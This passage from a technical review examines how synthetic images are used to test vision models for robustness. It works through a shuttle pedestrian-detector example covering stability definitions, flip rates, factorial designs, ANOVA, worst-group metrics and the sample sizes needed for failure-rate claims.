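The main objection is that testers rely on transfer in conditions where they lack the real images needed to measure it. The shuttle team may have real pictures of clear days and rainy evenings, but it wants synthetic pictures mostly for foggy nights, for which it has almost no real ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the assumption that fidelity measured on paired scenes carries over to new ones, and that they have not tested this.

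The error could be large. Suppose foggy nights make up 6% of scenes and the 400 pairs happen to contain none. The detector fails on 20% of synthetic foggy nights but on 50% of real ones, because the generator makes distant figures too crisp. The correction from the other conditions would lower the estimate for foggy nights to 19%. The estimate for the whole route would then be about 1.9 points too low, which is more than the stated margin of 1.5, and the team could not detect this error from the pairs.

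*Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* illustrates this difficulty. After comparing real and synthetic Cityscapes pictures, Rosenzweig and colleagues took label maps from the CARLA simulator and turned them into pictures with the same GAN. They argue that the GAN treats both kinds of map alike, so their findings from the Cityscapes comparison should still apply. The network's mean score on the new pictures was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the synthetic Cityscapes pictures. The simulated scenes may have been harder, or the GAN may work less well on simulator maps, but these explanations can't be separated without real pictures of the same scenes.

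Testers can examine the objection by holding back some of their real data. The shuttle team could set aside its real night pictures, use the other pairs to choose and correct its generator, and predict the detector's failure rate at night. Only then would it measure the actual rate on the pictures it set aside. By repeating this for each light and weather level, the team would learn how far off such predictions tend to be. Predictions for foggy nights may be even less accurate, since fog and darkness can interact, but the team would at least have a measured error to start from.

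The study by Loiseau and colleagues comes close to this design. They built their test without real photographs of bad weather and used such photographs only to check it, so the correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are evidence about conditions missing from the tester's own data. However, Stable Diffusion was itself trained on a huge collection of pictures that must have included plenty of snow and darkness. Loiseau and colleagues also generated images of flooded streets and burning buildings, but had no scores on real images to compare with these. Stammel and colleagues provide less evidence on this point, because their generator was trained on images from the same scanners it imitated, and they limit their claim to changes represented in its training data.

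Another response is to make the generator vary more than reality does, in the hope that real scenes fall within its range. After their first Captcha readers failed, Le and colleagues added random distortions that went beyond those in real Captchas. Networks trained on the new images read 81% of real Wikipedia Captchas but only 42% of Facebook's. Finding this difference required testing on real Captchas.

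A failure on synthetic images is easier to check in the real world than a success. If the detector misses a distant pedestrian in a dark coat on synthetic foggy nights, the team can rebuild the scene on a closed road with a dummy and a fog machine to see whether the failure is real. *3DB* did a similar check by rebuilding scenes in a studio. If the detector finds every pedestrian, the team has no particular scene to rebuild and has to decide how far to trust the generator.

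A few staged pictures in the doubtful conditions may therefore be more useful than hundreds of extra pairs in daylight. Badithela and colleagues suggest developing methods that concentrate real trials where simulation and reality differ most. The pairs would then not be a random sample of the domain, so the shuttle team would have to correct each condition separately and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. With 20 staged pairs of foggy nights, the estimate for that condition would have a wide margin of error, but it would no longer depend on how well the generator renders clear afternoons.

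## What it means for performance to be stable under variation

Once the shuttle team has a detection rate for each of its 36 conditions, it still has to decide whether the detector counts as stable. Researchers use at least three definitions of stability, and a detector can satisfy one and fail another on the same images.

### Three definitions

Let N be the model under test, x an image from the domain X, and f a nuisance factor from a list F. The generator turns x into Δ(x, f), a version of the image in which f has changed. Under the strictest definition, the output has to stay the same:

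N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)) for every x in X and every f in F

If stability means that the output stays exactly the same when the image varies, a tester can check it without knowing the correct answer, but harmless changes in output count as failures. A driving system that outputs an acceleration of −0.50 behind a blue car and −0.49 behind a green one is unstable by this definition, although it slows down both times.

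Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, test stated requirements instead. If P is a precondition on the image and Q a postcondition on the output, the requirement is:

P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x)) for every x in X

The arrow means that if P holds, Q must hold too, so an image for which P is false cannot violate the requirement. In one example, P is that the picture shows a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, and Q is that the classifier gives it one of the 59 ImageNet labels for birds. If a new background changes a robin's label from "robin" to "goldfinch", the requirement still holds, though an app for birdwatchers would need a stricter Q.

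In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues combine the two ideas. Writing x′ for the altered image Δ(x, f), they require:

(P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))) ⇒ (P(x′) ⇒ Q(N(x′))) for every x in X and every f in F_P

F_P contains only the factors that are irrelevant to P. Under the formula, a model that meets the requirement on the original image must also meet it on the altered one. Original images on which the model fails do not count against it, so a detector that misses every pedestrian satisfies the formula. Testers therefore also need to report how often the model meets the requirement itself.

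The remaining definition compares averages. If S(c) is the model's average score in condition c, and ε is a margin that somebody has chosen, the model is stable when:

|S(c) − S(c′)| ≤ ε for every pair of conditions c and c′

This works even if the images in the two conditions show different scenes. Some testers compare every condition with one reference, such as a clear day, and count only drops in performance.

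A model's performance can be stable but poor. A detector that finds 70% of pedestrians in all 36 conditions passes with any margin. One that finds 99% in 35 conditions and 90% in the last fails with a margin of 5 points, although it is better in every condition. If the test used only a margin, a developer could pass it by making the detector worse where it does well. The shuttle team should therefore add a minimum score. With a minimum of 95%, the first detector fails in every condition and the second fails in one.

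A detector that reports a pedestrian in every picture is harder to catch, because its output never changes and it never misses a pedestrian. The team needs some edits that change the correct answer, such as removing the pedestrian. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) scores models on such pairs, in which a small edit turns a harmful combination of picture and text into a harmless one. Its flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two predictions differ, and its correct flip rate is the share in which both are right. If the detector's answer changes in 90 of 100 pairs but both answers are right in only 85, both are wrong in the other 5 of those 90.

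### Flips and net accuracy

Suppose the shuttle team edits 100 daytime pictures of pedestrians to look like night, with these results:

| | Found at night | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| **Found by day** | 82 | 8 |
| **Missed by day** | 8 | 2 |

The detector finds the pedestrian in 90 of 100 pictures by day and 90 at night, but 16 results have flipped. If an edit breaks b correct results and repairs r wrong ones among n pictures, accuracy changes by (r − b)/n and the flip rate is (r + b)/n. Here b and r are both 8, so accuracy is unchanged and the flip rate is 16%. The detector no longer meets the requirement in 8 of the 90 pictures (8.9%) where it did by day. A model with more than two possible answers can also flip from one wrong answer to another, which raises the flip rate but not the accuracy.

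The flips don't matter for a forecast of overall accuracy, but they do if the team wants to know how darkness affects the detector. The eight new misses might all involve dark coats, and the eight repairs might all involve low sun in the original picture. The team would then have found two separate weaknesses that didn't show up in the average.

*perturber* (2026) reports the same effect in language models. Swapping easily confused words in exam questions left net accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, yet around fifty answers changed on each. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures by slightly changing the exposure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar accuracy on the original pictures, 93.2% and 91.8%, but their flip rates were 9.6% and 21.7%. Such rates depend on how many changes a tester tries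 on each picture, because several attempts are more likely to produce a flip than one. To build their benchmark, Jung and colleagues search for a variant that changes the answer, which takes about 13 calls to the model on average.

Some flipped answers come from the editing process itself, because an image model redraws the whole picture and may leave faint traces everywhere. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures this with a control in which the image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, is told to preserve the picture. The model under test judged whether a sentence was true of each of 500 pictures. Its answer flipped in 9.4% of cases when the editor removed an object, and in 3.6% when the editor was meant to change nothing. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Without the control,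 a tester would have attributed every flip that followed a removal to the missing object.

### Attributing instability to factors

The simplest way to find out which factor causes a drop is to change one factor in otherwise matched images. The team might start from clear daytime pictures, change only the light, and then change only the weather. Suppose it gets the first three of these detection rates and later adds the fourth:

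| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 98% | 94% |
| **Night** | 95% | 70% |

Darkness alone lowers the detection rate by 3 points, and fog alone lowers it by 4. If the two effects simply added up, the detector would find 91% of pedestrians on foggy nights, but it finds 70%. The 21-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, and a team can detect it only by changing both factors together.

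A full factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of factor levels, as in the table. The team can then estimate each factor's main effect, which is its average effect over the levels of the other factors, and the interactions between factors. In the table, the main effect of darkness is a loss of 13.5 points, the average of a 3-point loss in clear weather and a 24-point loss in fog. That average is far from the loss in either kind of weather, so the team should look for interactions before interpreting main effects.

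*AgroDesign* (2026), a software package for agricultural experiments, follows this order. In one example it finds no significant interaction between nitrogen and plant spacing (p = 0.262), then interprets the two main effects separately. But a small experiment can easily miss a real interaction, so such a result is weak evidence that none exists.

With many factors, testers often use a fractional factorial design, which contains only some of the combinations. This risks confounding, where two effects produce the same pattern in the results. For example, darkness and dark coats tend to occur together in pictures taken on winter evenings, so testers can't easily tell which one caused a model's errors.

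Confounding is harder to spot when a single factor is mixed up with an interaction. Suppose the shuttle team adds clothing to the two factors in the table and tests only four of the eight combinations: dark coats on clear days and foggy nights, and light coats on foggy days and clear nights. Every level appears twice, so the design looks balanced. Even if coats make no difference, the detector will find an average of 84% of the people in dark coats (98% and 70%) and 94.5% of those in light coats (94% and 95%). The team would blame dark coats for a loss caused by the combination of fog and darkness.

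Statisticians grade such designs by resolution. In a resolution III design like this one, at least one main effect is confounded with an interaction between two other factors. In a resolution IV design, no main effect is confounded with a two-factor interaction, but two-factor interactions may be confounded with one another.

### Analysis of variance

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether scores differ between the levels of a factor by more than chance would explain. It compares the variation between levels with the variation within them:

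F = mean square between levels / mean square within levels

Suppose the team measures the detector's loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. Three daytime pictures have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three night pictures have losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean loss is 0.2 for day, 0.5 for night and 0.35 overall. Each level mean is 0.15 from the overall mean, so the sum of squares between levels is 6 × 0.15² = 0.135. Dividing this by the number of levels minus one (2 − 1 = 1) leaves 0.135. Within the levels, the squared distances from the level means add up to 0.04. Dividing this by the number of pictures minus the number of levels (6 − 2 = 4) gives 0.01. F is the ratio of these two results, 0.135/0.01 = 13.5. If light made no difference, the two results would be equal on average.

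Omega squared (ω²) measures the size of an effect by estimating the share of all the variation that a factor explains. F does not measure effect size because it grows with the number of pictures. The numerator of ω² is the sum of squares between levels minus the part expected by chance, and the denominator is the total sum of squares plus the mean square within levels. In the example, ω² is (0.135 − 0.01) / (0.175 + 0.01), or about 0.68.

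The usual significance test assumes that measurements are independent, but those from matched images are not. If a lamp post half hides a pedestrian in a scene, it does so in all 36 versions. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) had a similar problem because it used the same slides in several settings. It therefore used ω² only to rank the factors, and required any effect to reappear in larger tests and with other models before drawing conclusions. The shuttle team could also compare each scene only with its own altered versions, which removes the differences between scenes.

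### Sarkar's designed experiments

In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) planted known flaws in small networks to test whether ANOVA can reveal why a vision model fails. One experiment used dSprites, a set of simple images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. The network had to name the shape, while scale, orientation and position were nuisance factors.

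The 30,000 training images contained two flaws. Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could use position as a shortcut. The images also covered only 5 of the 40 orientations, which left a gap in coverage. The network reached 100% accuracy on these images but only 49.9% on a balanced test set. Sarkar then calculated F for each factor from the network's losses on 5,000 other balanced images:

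| Factor | Planted flaw | F |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | None (this is the correct answer) | 219.7 |
| Orientation | Only 5 of 40 levels in training | 45.9 |
| Scale | None | 5.8 |
| Horizontal position | Reveals the shape in training | 2.1 |
| Vertical position | None | 1.5 |

The audit clearly revealed the orientation gap, and a separate comparison confirmed that accuracy fell most on orientations missing from training. The evidence for the position shortcut is much weaker. After correction for testing five factors, F was significant for horizontal position, but also for scale and vertical position. Under Sarkar's rule, a nuisance factor with a significant F and no coverage gap is a shortcut, yet the published table labels only horizontal position as one. Someone who did not know about the planted flaws would have suspected scale first.

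The low F probably comes from using one-way ANOVA, which tests one factor at a time. Suppose a network judges shape entirely by position, calling everything on the left a square, everything in the middle an ellipse and everything on the right a heart. In a balanced set it is right a third of the time at each position, so its average loss is about equal across positions even though position decides every answer. The shortcut would appear as an interaction between shape and position, which only a two-way analysis can detect. Sarkar acknowledges that one-way ANOVA captures only main effects and that strong interactions may call for a multi-way analysis with more images.

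The large F for shape shows that the network's losses were higher for some shapes than for others, not that the network used the shape. A perfect classifier would have almost no loss on any shape.

Another experiment tested whether the audit could detect entanglement in a generator. Sarkar drew coloured shapes with two versions of a program. In one, the style setting affected only the style. In the other, a rough style also made the shape 30% larger and a sketchy style made it 21% smaller. With the entangled version, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Both changes were in the expected direction, but F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although the style setting did not affect which shape was drawn. Testers also seldom have a version of their generator without entanglement for comparison. Without one, an F of 7.1 for style could equally mean that the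 model under test is sensitive to style. Measuring the size of the shapes in the generated images would test for entanglement more directly.

The proposed shortcut to a small test is also flawed. Sarkar describes a plan that tests five two-level factors in eight runs and says it has resolution IV. *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* lists the same plan as resolution III, with every main effect confounded with at least one two-factor interaction. The shuttle team could therefore make the same mistake with this plan as with the dark coats above. The flaw did not affect the published results, because the dSprites audit used 5,000 balanced images and a segmentation audit used 400.

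### Requirements and feature trees in SEFAR

Sarkar's method needs a generator with a fixed list of settings. *SEFAR* can also look for features that nobody listed. Its domain description consists of feature trees, in which broad features branch into narrower ones. For instance, the vehicle in front has a type (truck, bus or sedan) and a colour (black, green or blue). A vehicle can have only one type, but other branches can occur together. An underscore marks a branch as open, meaning it may contain features the tester has not named.

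The test proceeds in rounds:

1. The tester collects 100 images on which the model meets the requirement.
2. For each feature, an image-editing model receives a written instruction to change that feature and keep everything else, and makes 10 versions of every image, or 1,000 in total.
3. The software runs the model on the new images and records those on which it violates the postcondition.
4. A vision-language model compares each of these images with its original and describes what changed. Other software groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue".
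5. The most common groups become the features for the next round.

The last step matters because a colour that appears in many failures may be just as common among the successes. In the next round, the editor changes only that colour, which isolates the failure rate for that colour. If a branch is open, the vision-language model can also add features to the tree, as it did with teal.

Mozumder and colleagues tested three models. One outputs steering and acceleration for a simulated car, one finds pedestrians and traffic cones for an experimental NASA rover, and one finds big rocks on Mars. For the first two models, even the starting images came from generators, which the researchers had fine-tuned on images from the same domain.

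The researchers also checked whether the edited images still met the precondition. On average, 93.4% did: 91.3% for the car, 95.5% for the experimental rover and 99.7% for Mars. They used classifiers with an accuracy of about 95% to check the car and experimental rover images, and a vision-language model to check the Mars images. The lowest rate was 71.4%, for edits to the density of trees in a scene with a green traffic light. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that the classifier had rejected valid images.

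These are the failure rates for the car and for Mars:

| Requirement | Edited feature | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead | Vehicle: green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle: blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle: truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle: green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the road ahead is clear | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
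| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds | 0% |
| | Sun glare | 0% |

The result for green vehicles is the most convincing. Invalid edits are unlikely to explain a failure rate of 39.7% when the classifiers rejected only about 9% of the car images overall. The rates for blue vehicles and trucks are close enough to 9% that invalid edits might account for much of them. For example, if the editor moves a truck further away while drawing it, accelerating may be correct.

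The failure rates published by Mozumder and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that combined changes make the model more vulnerable. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general. Changing the lighting and the traffic light pole together produced a failure rate of 51.3%, higher than the 29.1% and 26.7% for the separate changes. But if the two changes caused failures independently, the expected combined rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.291) × (1 − 0.267), or 48%, so there is little sign that they interact.

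The Mars model's weakness in dust storms, an example from the start of the paper, is small. In a set of 1,000 tests, 2.4% is 24 failures, which could come from as few as three of the original images. In some of these failures, the dust may also have hidden the rocks.

### Null results and what they leave open

The average failure rate in *SEFAR* is 16.3%, but this leaves out most of the cases where changing a whole feature tree caused no failures. Changing the whole background caused no violations of four of the seven driving rules. The Mars model had no failures when the editor changed the surface elements, or when it changed the weather without specifying a kind. Including these cases would lower the average.

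If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3% (a common rule divides 3 by the number of tests). Here the 1,000 images are ten versions each of 100 originals. If failures depend mainly on the original scene, the images are closer to 100 independent tests, and the limit is about 3%.

Background changes often broke the two driving rules against steering left, with failure rates of 90.3% and 85.6%, but never broke the two rules against steering right. They also often broke the rule that requires the car to accelerate, but never the rules that require it to slow down or not to accelerate. This pattern suggests that the edited backgrounds made the model steer further left and accelerate less in nearly every scene. If so, the absence of failures under some rules shows only that the output moved in a direction those rules allow, not that it was stable.

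The size of the shift is uncertain because the rules have sharp limits. *RBT4DNN*, the source of the car model and its rules, counts any steering value on the wrong side of zero as a violation. The model's mean squared error for steering was 0.010, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so some violations may be smaller than the model's ordinary errors. Mozumder and colleagues do not report a control in which the editor changes nothing, although an editor from the same family flipped 3.6% of answers in such a control. They also start only from images on which the model passes. It may pass some of these only narrowly, so even a meaningless alteration could push them over the limit. The test can't find alterations that repair a failure, so a 10% failure rate does not mean that accuracy has fallen by 10 points.

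### Setting the margin

Some limits come from the law. The Virginia Driving Code forbids following another vehicle too closely, and drivers there commonly learn to keep two to four seconds behind. *RBT4DNN* turns this into the rule against accelerating within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead. The rule is weaker than the law so that every violation of it should also break the law, but this can fail in slow traffic. At 18 km/h a vehicle travels 10 metres in two seconds, so below that speed a gap of 9 metres can be legal. The shuttle, which never exceeds 25 km/h, would need a distance that depends on its speed.

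No traffic law sets a margin for how many points a detector may lose in fog. Hu and colleagues took human performance as their standard, but a shuttle operator may want something stricter. Developers can explain what the detector can do, but they have an interest in a generous margin. The operator and the safety authority are better placed to choose it, based on how often the detector can miss a person without making the bus unsafe, given its brakes and any other sensors. They should choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick one that the detector already meets.

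The same margin allows a larger relative increase in errors when performance is high. A fall in detection rate from 99.9% to 98.9% multiplies the number of missed pedestrians by eleven, while a fall from 70% to 69% increases it by only about 3%. A team with a very accurate detector may therefore want to limit the ratio of miss rates as well as the difference between them.

Statistical significance cannot replace a margin, because a tiny but regular difference can produce a huge F when a network makes almost no errors. In Sarkar's segmentation experiment, F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 after the network was retrained to ignore other factors, which Sarkar interprets as sensitivity moving from one factor to another. But the network's mean intersection over union on balanced test scenes had reached 0.998. If the three camera angles were equally common and the score is an average over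 images, even the worst angle must have averaged at least 0.994.

The team can claim stability only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between two conditions lies within the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the detector finds 98% of 10,000 pedestrians by day and 97.5% of another 10,000 at dusk. The difference is statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 points, so the detector is stable between day and dusk. For foggy nights, the team has only 50 pictures, and the detector finds the pedestrian in 45 of them, compared with 49 of 50 on clear days. This difference is not statistically significant, but its interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 17. The team can't call the detector stable or unstable on foggy nights until it has tested more pictures.

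## Average performance, rare conditions and the worst case

Suppose the shuttle team has tested every condition with enough pictures to know the true detection rates. The detector finds 98% of pedestrians in each of 35 conditions, but only 60% in the remaining one, where the pedestrian is far away in dark clothing on a foggy night. That condition makes up 0.5% of encounters (one pedestrian in one scene). The team could truthfully report a detection rate of 97.8%, the average over all encounters, or 60%, the rate in the worst condition.

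### Six summaries of the same results

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-weighted average | 0.995 × 98% + 0.005 × 60% | 97.8% found |
| Unweighted average over conditions | (35 × 98% + 60%) / 36 | 96.9% found |
| Average over the worst 1% of encounters | (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98%) / 1 | 79% found |
| Worst-condition score | The lowest of the 36 rates | 60% found |
| Probability of failure | 100% − 97.8% | 2.2% missed |
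| Worst case | One missed pedestrian is enough | A miss |

The frequency-weighted average is the detection rate the operator can expect over a year, if the frequencies are right. The bad condition lowers it by only 0.2 points. The unweighted average doesn't require frequencies, but it depends on how the team divided up the conditions. If the team split "day" into morning and afternoon, there would be 48 conditions and the unweighted average would rise to 97.2% without any change to the detector.

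Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the average over the worst share of encounters. The tester chooses a share α and some attributes, such as the shuttle's four factors. Among all groups that these attributes can describe and that make up at least α of the encounters, the measure takes the one with the highest average loss. In finance, this is known as conditional value at risk. If μ(Z) is the average loss for attributes Z, here the miss rate in a condition, then:

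W = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }

The best η is the miss rate at the boundary of the worst α of encounters. For α = 1%, that is the ordinary miss rate of 2%. The miss rate in the bad condition is 38 points higher, and this condition occurs in 0.5% of encounters, so the average excess over all encounters is 0.19 points. Dividing by α gives 19 points, and adding η gives W = 21%, so the detection rate in the worst 1% of encounters is 79%.

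The result depends heavily on the attributes. The detector misses 2.2% of pedestrians, so if the team ranked individual encounters instead of conditions, the detection rate in the worst 1% would be zero.

Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the size of the smallest group the user wants to protect. In data on patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, they chose 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. A tester can also fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α that meets it. If the shuttle's operator accepts a miss rate of 5%, the smallest α is about 6.3%. The miss rate is then at most 5% in any group of encounters at least that large, however the team combines the four factors. The bad condition is much smaller, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

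The probability of failure is the chance that the model fails on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. For the shuttle's mix of encounters, it is 100% minus the weighted average. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) also defines the probabilistic robustness of a single image, which is the share of random variations of that image for which the model's output stays the same. A team could use this to find scenes in which the detector is fragile. Of the 15 papers in Zhao's survey, only two apply semantic changes to images, such as rotation, and most of the others use random pixel noise.

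A model's worst case is its lowest performance on any input in the domain, including inputs nobody has tested. If a detector is scored only on whether it finds a pedestrian, a single miss gives it the lowest possible worst-case score. Almost every real detector would get that score, so it can't help a team choose between two of them. A team that finds no misses in its tests still can't conclude that there are none.

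### Failures inside a single score

A score for one condition, or even one picture, is often an average too. Rosenzweig and colleagues point out that errors can cancel out in a segmentation score such as mean intersection over union, and that different kinds of error can add up to the same total. For example, a picture might contain a near pedestrian covering 9,900 pixels and a distant one covering 100. A network scores 9,900/10,000, or 99%, for that class if it misses the distant pedestrian completely but makes no other mistake on people. It gets the same score if it finds both but trims 100 pixels from the near pedestrian's outline.

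To address this, they record what share of each class's pixels the network labels correctly and what share it assigns to each other class. This shows whether the network mistakes people for cyclists or for road. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show where the errors are, so the two networks above would still look the same if both labelled the lost 100 pixels as road. Counting the people missed at each distance would distinguish the two networks.

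Detection rates have a similar problem because they count every pedestrian equally. If a detector finds 98 of 100 people, and both of the people it misses are among the 10 in the path of the bus, it detects 80% of the people who matter most.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gives an extreme example from commercial models. The models had to say which way each symbol pointed on charts like those used in eye tests. In its fast mode, Gemini read 43% of symbols correctly overall. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, Gemini and Claude both scored about 0% in their fast modes, while GPT read the chart almost perfectly. When they were wrong, Gemini tended to answer "right" and Claude "down". Gemini's answers were also 96% consistent with one another, so asking again would not have exposed the problem.

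### Why the lowest observed score misleads

In practice the team doesn't know the true rates. Suppose it tests 20 pictures per condition, and the detector's true rate is 95% in all 36 conditions. In any one condition, the chance that the detector finds 17 pedestrians or fewer, a score of 85% or less, is 7.5%. The chance that at least one condition scores that low is 1 − 0.925³⁶, or about 94%, even though the detector is equally good in all of them. The chance that at least one scores 80% or less is 44%.

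Dividing the same domain into more conditions tends to lower the minimum for the same detector. With 9 conditions instead of 36, the chance of a minimum of 85% or less would be only 51%. Minimums from tests with different numbers of conditions therefore aren't directly comparable.

Small samples can also hide a real weakness. If the true detection rate in one condition is 80%, the detector still has a 7% chance of finding at least 19 of 20 pedestrians there.

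Some benchmarks exclude very small groups. *FOCUS* (2026), which tests models on photographs of the retina, skips a comparison if the smaller group has fewer than 10 images, or fewer than 5 when it compares good and poor image quality. This removes the most extreme results, but in a group of 5 a single error still changes accuracy by 20 percentage points. The benchmark also reports differences between the quality groups as absolute values, so chance differences in either direction add to the apparent gap.

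### Separating weak conditions from unlucky ones

The simplest remedy is to report a confidence interval for each condition. For 17 pedestrians found out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 97%, so a true detection rate of 95% is quite possible. For 12 out of 20, it runs from 36% to 81%.

With 36 conditions, even correct 95% intervals will sometimes miss the true rate, so the team also needs to correct for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, which leaves 0.14% for each condition. The team could then conclude that the true rate in a condition is below 95% only if the model found 14 or fewer of 20 pedestrians. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/36, the next smallest with 5%/35 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't significant.

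*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) compares four vision-language models. Their accuracies ranged from 92.5% to 94.2% on clean inputs, but from 41.3% to 59.9% with blurred pictures and misleading text. All six pairwise differences under stress remained significant after Holm's correction, which had little effect because the gaps were large and there were 2,000 test items.

The correction prevents false alarms but makes real weaknesses easier to miss, especially with 20 pictures per condition. A condition with a true accuracy of 60% would meet the threshold of 14 or fewer correct answers about 87% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 80% would meet it only 20% of the time.

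Testing again with new images avoids much of this trade-off. The team could generate 200 new scenes for each of the three lowest-scoring conditions and report only the new scores. A condition that scored low by chance will probably return to about 95%, while one that the model handles badly will stay low. The team has to leave out the old images because it chose those conditions for their low scores on them.

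Choosing the best of many results can mislead researchers in the same way. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared methods for reducing performance differences between groups, and used validation images to choose a version of each method. On those images, the chosen versions of one method, DFR, did better than ordinary training for both groups on all seven datasets. On separate test images, they did so on only two.

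Another option is to combine each condition's score with the average for similar conditions. Suppose similar conditions average 95%, and the team gives that average the same weight as 20 pictures. A score of 17 out of 20 then becomes (17 + 19)/40, or 90%. This makes the estimates less noisy, but it overestimates performance in a condition that is much worse than the others. A score of 12 out of 20 becomes 77.5%, although the true rate may well be 60%.

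When the attributes are continuous or very numerous, Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from them. They fit this model on one part of the data and calculate the worst-share average on another. They then correct the result by the average difference between actual and predicted losses in the group that the second model identified as worst. If the second model underestimates a weakness because it smooths the losses, the correction can recover some of the missing loss.

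A team could also put an interval around the minimum score. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient data, draws 1,000 bootstrap samples and takes the worst group's score in each. This allows for the worst group changing from sample to sample. It doesn't remove the downward bias, though, because taking the lowest score in each sample still favors groups that scored low by chance.

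### How many images a claim needs

If a detector fails on 1% of images of a rare condition, the chance that it handles n independent images of that condition without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A team that tests 299 such images and sees no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate for that condition is below 1%.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Images needed |
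|---|---|
| Below 1% in one condition, with no failures | 299 |
| Below 1% in one condition, with at most one failure | 473 |
| Below 1% in one condition, with at most two failures | 628 |
| Below 1% in all 36 conditions jointly, with no failures | 655 per condition, or 23,580 in total |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, so 0.99ⁿ has to fall below 5%/36. In every row the images must be independent, so ten edited versions of one street scene don't count as ten images.

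The team has to choose the number of permitted failures before testing. If it plans for 299 images, sees a failure and keeps adding images until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

These numbers protect the public from a bad detector, but a good one may also fail the test. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 images without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both risks. If p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the lower rate the team expects, the number of images must be at least:

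n = (z₁₋α × √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here α is the risk of rejecting a detector with failure rate p, β is the risk of accepting one with failure rate p₀, and each z is a value from the normal distribution (1.645 for a risk of 5%). With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5% and both risks at 5%, the team needs about 3,130 images to test a single condition.

If the team sampled conditions in proportion to how often they occur, it would need about 60,000 encounters to get 299 pictures of the shuttle's bad condition. A generator can produce those 299 pictures directly.

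Testing on more images can't support an arbitrarily strict claim. In Wiesbrock's example, a railway system may miss at most one person in 100 million, and showing that it meets this limit would take about 300 million independent images without a failure. If the generator mislabelled only one image in a million, the test would produce about 300 apparent failures, and the team would have to check each of them.

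### Worst-group results for vision models

Researchers usually call the worst-condition score "worst-group accuracy". To make Waterbirds, a standard test set, researchers pasted land birds and water birds onto pictures of land and water. Most training images show a bird on its usual background, so a model can do well by looking at the background. The four groups are the combinations of bird and background, and the model usually does worst on birds with an unusual background.

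Group DRO, an early remedy, gives more weight during training to the group with the highest loss. It requires a group label for every training image. Another method, JTT, trains a model once, then trains again with extra weight on the images the first model got wrong. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares the two methods on Waterbirds. Group DRO had an average accuracy of 93.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. JTT's average was almost the same, 93.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%.

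Tan and colleagues doubt that such methods beat careful ordinary training. They tuned each method separately on seven datasets, including faces, skin lesions and Waterbirds. On test images, Group DRO did better than ordinary training for both groups on one dataset and worse for both groups on five. RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and wasn't designed to help any particular group, did better for both groups on all seven. They also warn that Waterbirds may be too simple, because many methods improve results on it but not on datasets of people.

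Their Waterbirds results also show how much the choice of groups matters. They grouped the images by background alone, and with ordinary training, accuracy differed by only 2.9 points between the two backgrounds. But their equalized odds score, which compares the backgrounds separately for each kind of bird and would be 100 if there were no difference, was only 66.5. The model probably did better on water birds over water and on land birds over land, and these differences largely cancelled out when the researchers combined the two kinds of bird.

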